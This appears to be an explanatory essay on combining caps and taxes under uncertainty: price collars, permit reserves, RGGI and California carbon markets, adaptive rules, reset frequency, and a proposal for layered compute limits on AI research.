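*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) is the basis for most later designs that combine a cap and a tax. The government issues a fixed number of permits and sells extra ones to anyone who will pay a set maximum price. It also pays a set minimum price for any permit that a firm doesn't use. This keeps the permit price between the two, an arrangement economists call a price collar. A government that auctions its permits can create the floor more cheaply by refusing to sell below the minimum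 price.

In the original robot example, harm rises by $600 with each additional million robots, and surprises raise or lower the value of every robot by $16,000. Suppose the government caps robots at 50 million and keeps the permit price between $40,000 and $60,000. If robots turn out to be more valuable than expected, firms buy extra permits at $60,000 until there are 56 million robots, 4 million short of the best number. If robots turn out to be less valuable, firms want 44 million at $40,000, which is 4 million too many. The loss is $12.8 billion either way, compared with $28.8 billion under a $50,000 tax and $80 billion under a plain cap.

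A collar from $44,000 to $56,000 would lead to the best number in both of the example's outcomes, but only because there are just two. If the surprise were $8,000, firms would buy 52 million when the best number was 55 million. If it were $24,000, they would buy 68 million when the best number was 65 million.

A collar sets a floor and a ceiling on the permit price. It is the same as a plain cap if the floor is zero and there is no ceiling, and the same as a tax if the floor and ceiling are equal. The best collar is therefore at least as good as the best cap or the best tax, but a badly chosen one can be much worse. For example, if the harm from an additional robot rises by $3,000 for every million robots, the cap is 20 million and the expected permit price is $80,000. If robots then turned out to be more valuable than expected, a ceiling of $82,000 would lead to 34 million robots, which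 is 10 million too many, and cost society $200 billion. A plain cap would cost society $32 billion. The ceiling would have to be above $88,000 for the collar to do better than the plain cap.

### Why a ceiling is dangerous near a threshold

Near a threshold, where a cap is the safer choice, a price ceiling on permits removes the limit just when firms most want to exceed it. In the earlier example, people lose the ability to switch robots off somewhere between 45 and 55 million robots, at a cost of $10 trillion. The government caps robots at 45 million and expects permits to cost $105,000. If it also promises unlimited permits at $110,000 and robots prove more valuable than expected, firms buy 56 million, and people are certain to lose the ability to switch them off.

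A price floor carries no such risk, because it can only reduce the number of robots. The government could also keep the price ceiling but limit the extra permits, for example by capping robots at 42 million and holding another 3 million permits in reserve. The total could never pass 45 million, but the permit price could still rise above the ceiling once the reserve ran out.

### A reserve that ran out

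The north-eastern American states in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), which caps carbon from power stations, use this kind of reserve. When the auction price would otherwise exceed a trigger, the states sell extra permits on top of the cap, up to 10% of the year's budget, according to the Vermont Department of Public Service's *2025 Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative Annual Report* (2026). They rarely needed the reserve at first, and their sale of 3.9 million reserve permits in 2021 was only the third, according to RTO Insider's *RGGI Price Hits Record High, Jumps 40% over Last Auction*.

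Since then the reserve has run out quickly. The table uses results from RGGI (2025), RGGI's *Auction 71 Market Monitor Report* (2026), RGGI (2026) and *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026).

| Auction | Trigger price | Reserve permits available | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $17.03 | 8.1 million | $19.76 |
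| March 2026 | $18.22 | 7.8 million | $24.99 |
| June 2026 | $18.22 | none | $35.00 |
| September 2026 | $18.22 | 1.1 million | $37.65 |

Part of the price rise in 2026 happened because Virginia rejoined RGGI in July, six months sooner than most traders expected and with fewer permits than its power plants needed. When RGGI announced in May that it was monitoring the market, the price fell to $37 because traders feared that the states would intervene, according to Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2026). The price then rose to about $45 as traders concluded that the states could do little that year.

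A 10% reserve would also be too small for robots. In the original example, it would add 5 million permits and lower the price after a good surprise only from $66,000 to $61,000. The RGGI states have decided to enlarge their reserve from 2027 and add a second one with a higher trigger price, according to Mondaq's *RGGI Third Program Review Concludes*. They are also abolishing a mechanism that withheld permits when the price was low.

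California has tested a price floor more seriously. In May 2016 firms bought only about a tenth of the permits on offer, partly because they doubted that the market would continue after 2020. The state refused to sell below its floor of $12.73, kept the unsold permits and sold many of them after the price recovered. Since 2021 California has also had a true price ceiling, at which it must sell as many permits as firms want and spend the money on cutting emissions elsewhere. In 2024 the floor was about $24 and the ceiling about $88. The price has stayed far below the ceiling, and in November 2026 permits sold for $32.88 at California's joint auction with Québec, according to the Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026).

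### Letting the number follow the price

A government can avoid choosing a floor and a ceiling by selling more permits as the price rises. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *Quantities with Prices*, propose auctions that work this way. In the robot example, the government would offer 40 million permits at $44,000 and another million for every $600 the price rises above that. The auction would end at 60 million robots and $56,000 after a good surprise, and at 40 million and $44,000 after a bad one. Both are the best possible results. Firms would learn the price at the auction, whereas under Kaplow and Shavell's rising charge they would have to guess how many robots everyone else will buy that year.

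Karp and Traeger (2025), in *Smart Cap*, reach the same result with certificates that cover more robots as their price rises. Suppose the government issues 50 million certificates and announces in advance how many robots each will cover at every price. At $50,000, a certificate covers one robot. At $67,200 it covers 1.2 robots, so there are 60 million robots and owners pay $56,000 for each. At $35,200 it covers 0.8 robots, so there are 40 million. The government needs to estimate only the harm to write the schedule.

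The smart cap would also weaken the waterbed effect. If hospitals stopped using robots, so that firms wanted 5 million fewer at every price, the certificate price would fall, each certificate would cover fewer robots, and the total number of robots would fall by about 3 million. But a firm with ten certificates wouldn't know whether it could run eight robots or twelve. Karp and Traeger expect traders to sell contracts that guarantee a fixed amount.

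Under either design, the cap should respond less to the price if the surprises that make robots more valuable also make them more harmful. In some of Karp and Traeger's calculations for carbon, the cap should even shrink when emitting becomes more valuable. In a deal between two rival governments, a government that wanted more robots could loosen the cap by having its state-owned companies bid up the price.

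A government can also tie a cap to something other than the permit price, such as economic output. *Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) finds that whether this helps depends partly on how the index varies and how closely it follows the best quantity. For compute, the natural index would be algorithmic efficiency, but Ho and colleagues' estimates of its yearly improvement vary so widely that a cap tied to it might shrink far too much or not at all.

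### Rules that react a year late

Switzerland designed its carbon tax to rise when the country missed an emissions target. The tax began in 2008 at 12 francs a ton of CO2 from heating oil and gas, and the government set limits in advance for emissions in certain years, above which the rate would go up. The country missed several targets, and the rate climbed to 120 francs without parliament having to vote on each increase. In 2020, emissions from heating fuels were 31% below their 1990 level instead of the required 33%, so the rate rose from 96 to 120 francs in January 2022. The automatic increases ended there because 120 francs was the legal maximum and voters had rejected a higher one in 2021.

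A tax like this can cause trouble because it reacts to the previous year's number of robots. Suppose the government charges a yearly tax on each robot equal to the harm one more robot would have done the year before. After a good surprise in the original example, firms own 66 million robots in the first year, then 56 million, 62 million and 59 million, and the number settles at the best level of 60 million. But suppose a robot's value falls by only $250 with each additional million. Firms then own 158 million robots in the first year, 5 million in the second and 373 million in the third. Real firms would see the swings coming and react less wildly, but the rule would still be dangerous.

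As an alternative to their smart cap, Karp and Traeger suggest setting each year's cap from the previous year's permit price. This has the opposite weakness, because if the cap moves all the way to the number that last year's price implies, the swings die down only if harm rises faster than value falls. In the original example it doesn't, and the cap goes from 50 million to 77 million and then to 32 million. A government could avoid these swings by moving the cap only part of the way each year, but then it would take longer to correct a mistake.

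### What a government learns from prices and sales

The permit price under a cap, or the number of robots sold under a tax, can reveal that robots are worth more or less to firms than expected. But the government can correct its rule exactly only if it knows how quickly the value of another robot falls as firms add more. If permits under the 50 million cap sell for $66,000, raising the cap to 60 million is right when each additional million robots lowers that value by $1,000. If each additional million lowers it by only $250, the cap should rise to 69 million. Similarly, if firms buy 66 million robots under a $50,000 tax, raising the tax to $56,000 is right in the $1,000 case. In the $250 case, that increase would cut the number to 42 million, though the best number would be 55 million.

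The government could learn the slope of firms' demand for robots by changing the tax and watching how many they buy. *Dynamic aspects of effluent taxation under uncertainty* (1984) describes a balance between being cautious, because the response is uncertain, and probing to learn more about it. The paper also warns that estimates will be biased if the government ignores how firms' responses change over time. This bias would be hard to avoid with machines that multiply quickly. If a government raised a tax on chips and compute still grew 2.5-fold that year, it couldn't easily tell whether the tax had failed or had prevented much faster growth. Prices and sales also wouldn't show how much harm the machines cause.

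### When firms expect the rule to change

Pizer and Prest (2020), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, show that a cap can be better than a tax, whatever the slopes of marginal benefit and marginal harm, because firms that expect a correction may act on it early. Suppose a cap allows 50 million robots this year, each year's harm depends only on the number of robots used that year, and firms can borrow next year's permits. Robots turn out to be worth $16,000 more than expected, both this year and next. Firms know that the government will issue enough permits next year to bring the price to $56,000. Nobody will pay more than that for a permit today, so firms borrow 10 million permits and use 60 million robots, the best number, before the government has changed anything. Under a $50,000 tax, firms would use 66 million robots this year, whatever tax they expected next year.

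This works only if the government corrects the cap well and firms predict the correction. If firms expect politicians to give in and let the price fall to $30,000 next year, they will borrow enough permits to use 86 million robots now. Pizer and Prest conclude that under more realistic assumptions the advantage shifts back towards a tax. Borrowing is also risky if the worry is losing control of the machines, though saved permits could serve some of the same purpose.

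A tax on purchases can also work badly if firms expect it to rise, because they will rush to buy first. When Norway reduced its tax breaks for electric cars on 1 January 2023, new car registrations fell from almost 40,000 in December to fewer than 2,000 in January. Suppose a $100,000 robot carries a $50,000 tax that will rise to $100,000 in six months. Buying now saves $50,000, while borrowing the $150,000 for six months at 5% a year costs about $3,700, so firms would buy robots they had no use for yet. If investors could earn 85% a year elsewhere, as they might in the *AI 2040* scenario, tying up the money would cost about $54,000, more than the tax saved, so firms would buy early only if the robots could start work.

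A yearly tax on every robot in use would remove most of the incentive to buy robots before a rate increase, because the higher rate would also apply to robots bought earlier. A cap already in force also prevents a rush, unless firms can borrow permits. But an AI company that expected a tighter limit on training in June would start its largest run in May.

### How often to reset

Karp and Traeger report that governments have usually set and revised caps and taxes over 5 to 10 years. The table compares this and other delays with the growth of a stock that doubles every year.

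| Rule | Delay | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU carbon market, from the surplus to a working reserve | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| Usual period for revising a cap or tax | 5–10 years | 32- to 1,024-fold |
| RGGI's latest changes, from agreement to start | 18 months | 2.8-fold |
| Switzerland's last increase, after the end of the year it missed its target | 1 year | 2-fold |
| Singapore's car quota | 3 months | 19% |
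| EU permit auctions | 2 weeks | 3% |

The RGGI states agreed on their changes in July 2025, and in August 2026 New York became the first state to finalise its rules (Courtin, 2026, *States are moving forward to strengthen the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*). A limit on robots that needed this much legislation for every change would always be out of date.

Resetting the cap or tax every quarter would probably be often enough if the number of robots doubled every year. Suppose a tax is meant to let the number grow from 10 million to 20 million in a year, but firms buy 30% more new robots than planned. The number would be about 5% above the target after three months and 15% above it after a year. But a new robot factory takes six months to two years to build, and its owners need to know roughly what the rule will be when it opens. Lawmakers could fix the formula for several years and let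 officials update the numbers every three months, as Singapore does with its car quota. The updates would then be routine, and companies would have fewer chances to lobby for a looser rule.

### Layered limits on AI research

felipecalerof proposes a combination for AI companies in which the limits can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. The main limit is a yearly cap on the compute each company uses for research and development. A tax applies below the cap and rises as the company approaches it, but small users pay nothing. For example, a company might pay nothing on its first 50,000 chips and a rising rate on the next 150,000, and be forbidden to use more. A separate limit on single training runs stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model.

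The proposal uses a cap for sudden dangers, such as losing control of AI, and a tax for harms that grow gradually as society struggles to adapt. This agrees with Weitzman's result. Unlike Roberts and Spence's design, the proposal doesn't let companies exceed the cap by paying a ceiling price, which makes sense if the danger has a threshold.

felipecalerof's argument for adjustable limits is that time is most useful shortly before a danger appears, when researchers can study AI systems close to the dangerous ones. Suppose AI's ability rises by one point a month and this useful period covers 12 points. With no limit, it lasts a year. A six-month pause before it begins delays it without making it longer, and may make it shorter, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and companies catch up quickly afterwards. If progress after the pause were twice as fast, the useful period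 would last only six months. Halving the speed throughout the period would make it last two years.

The stored-up progress, which felipecalerof calls an overhang, also makes a limit harder to enforce, because breaking it becomes cheaper and more rewarding every month. A tax reduces some of this pressure because companies can pay to use more compute as it becomes more valuable, but for the same reason it slows them less over time. felipecalerof adds that a five-year limit might also reduce demand for chips enough to slow their improvement, which would keep the overhang smaller.

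Limiting research compute has an advantage over limiting the number of chips, because it slows the improvement in algorithms that weakens other caps. But a cap on each company doesn't limit the total. If five companies each reach a cap of 200,000 chips, they use a million, and a sixth company could add another 200,000. felipecalerof admits that the cap would hold back only the leaders while others caught up, and that companies might split themselves up to get more allowances or label research as customer service. The proposal would also raise the cap for companies whose safety plans are approved, so lenient reviewers could loosen it, as they could with Christoph's risk-weighted permits.

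felipecalerof prefers this to tradable permits because an operation used in frontier research is more dangerous than one used by a start-up. The cost is that a rising tax makes companies pay different rates for the same extra chip, so some compute goes to less valuable research. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, study this trade-off for polluters. They find that rates should rise steeply when the regulator is very unsure about costs overall, and more gently when firms visibly differ from one another. AI companies fit both descriptions, so the right steepness is unclear.

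To address job losses, felipecalerof suggests a tax on using AI that is higher for more capable models, on the assumption that these replace workers while weaker models mostly help them. Officials would check this assumption against employment data. They would switch to a flat rate if job losses depended on the amount of AI use rather than the models' capability, and they would drop the tax if there were no job losses. Freely downloadable models would limit how high the rate could go.

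Someone would have to decide when to tighten or loosen the limits. felipecalerof doubts that a central body could react quickly enough and suggests automatic triggers, such as dangerous results in safety tests or a jump in how much AI speeds up research. Another option is a schedule that applies unless officials override it. A government could introduce weak limits early so that the system is ready when needed, but felipecalerof notes that officials with the power to slow AI might use it even when a better tool is available. The government could start by requiring companies to report how they use their compute, which would prepare it for any of these limits without slowing anyone down.
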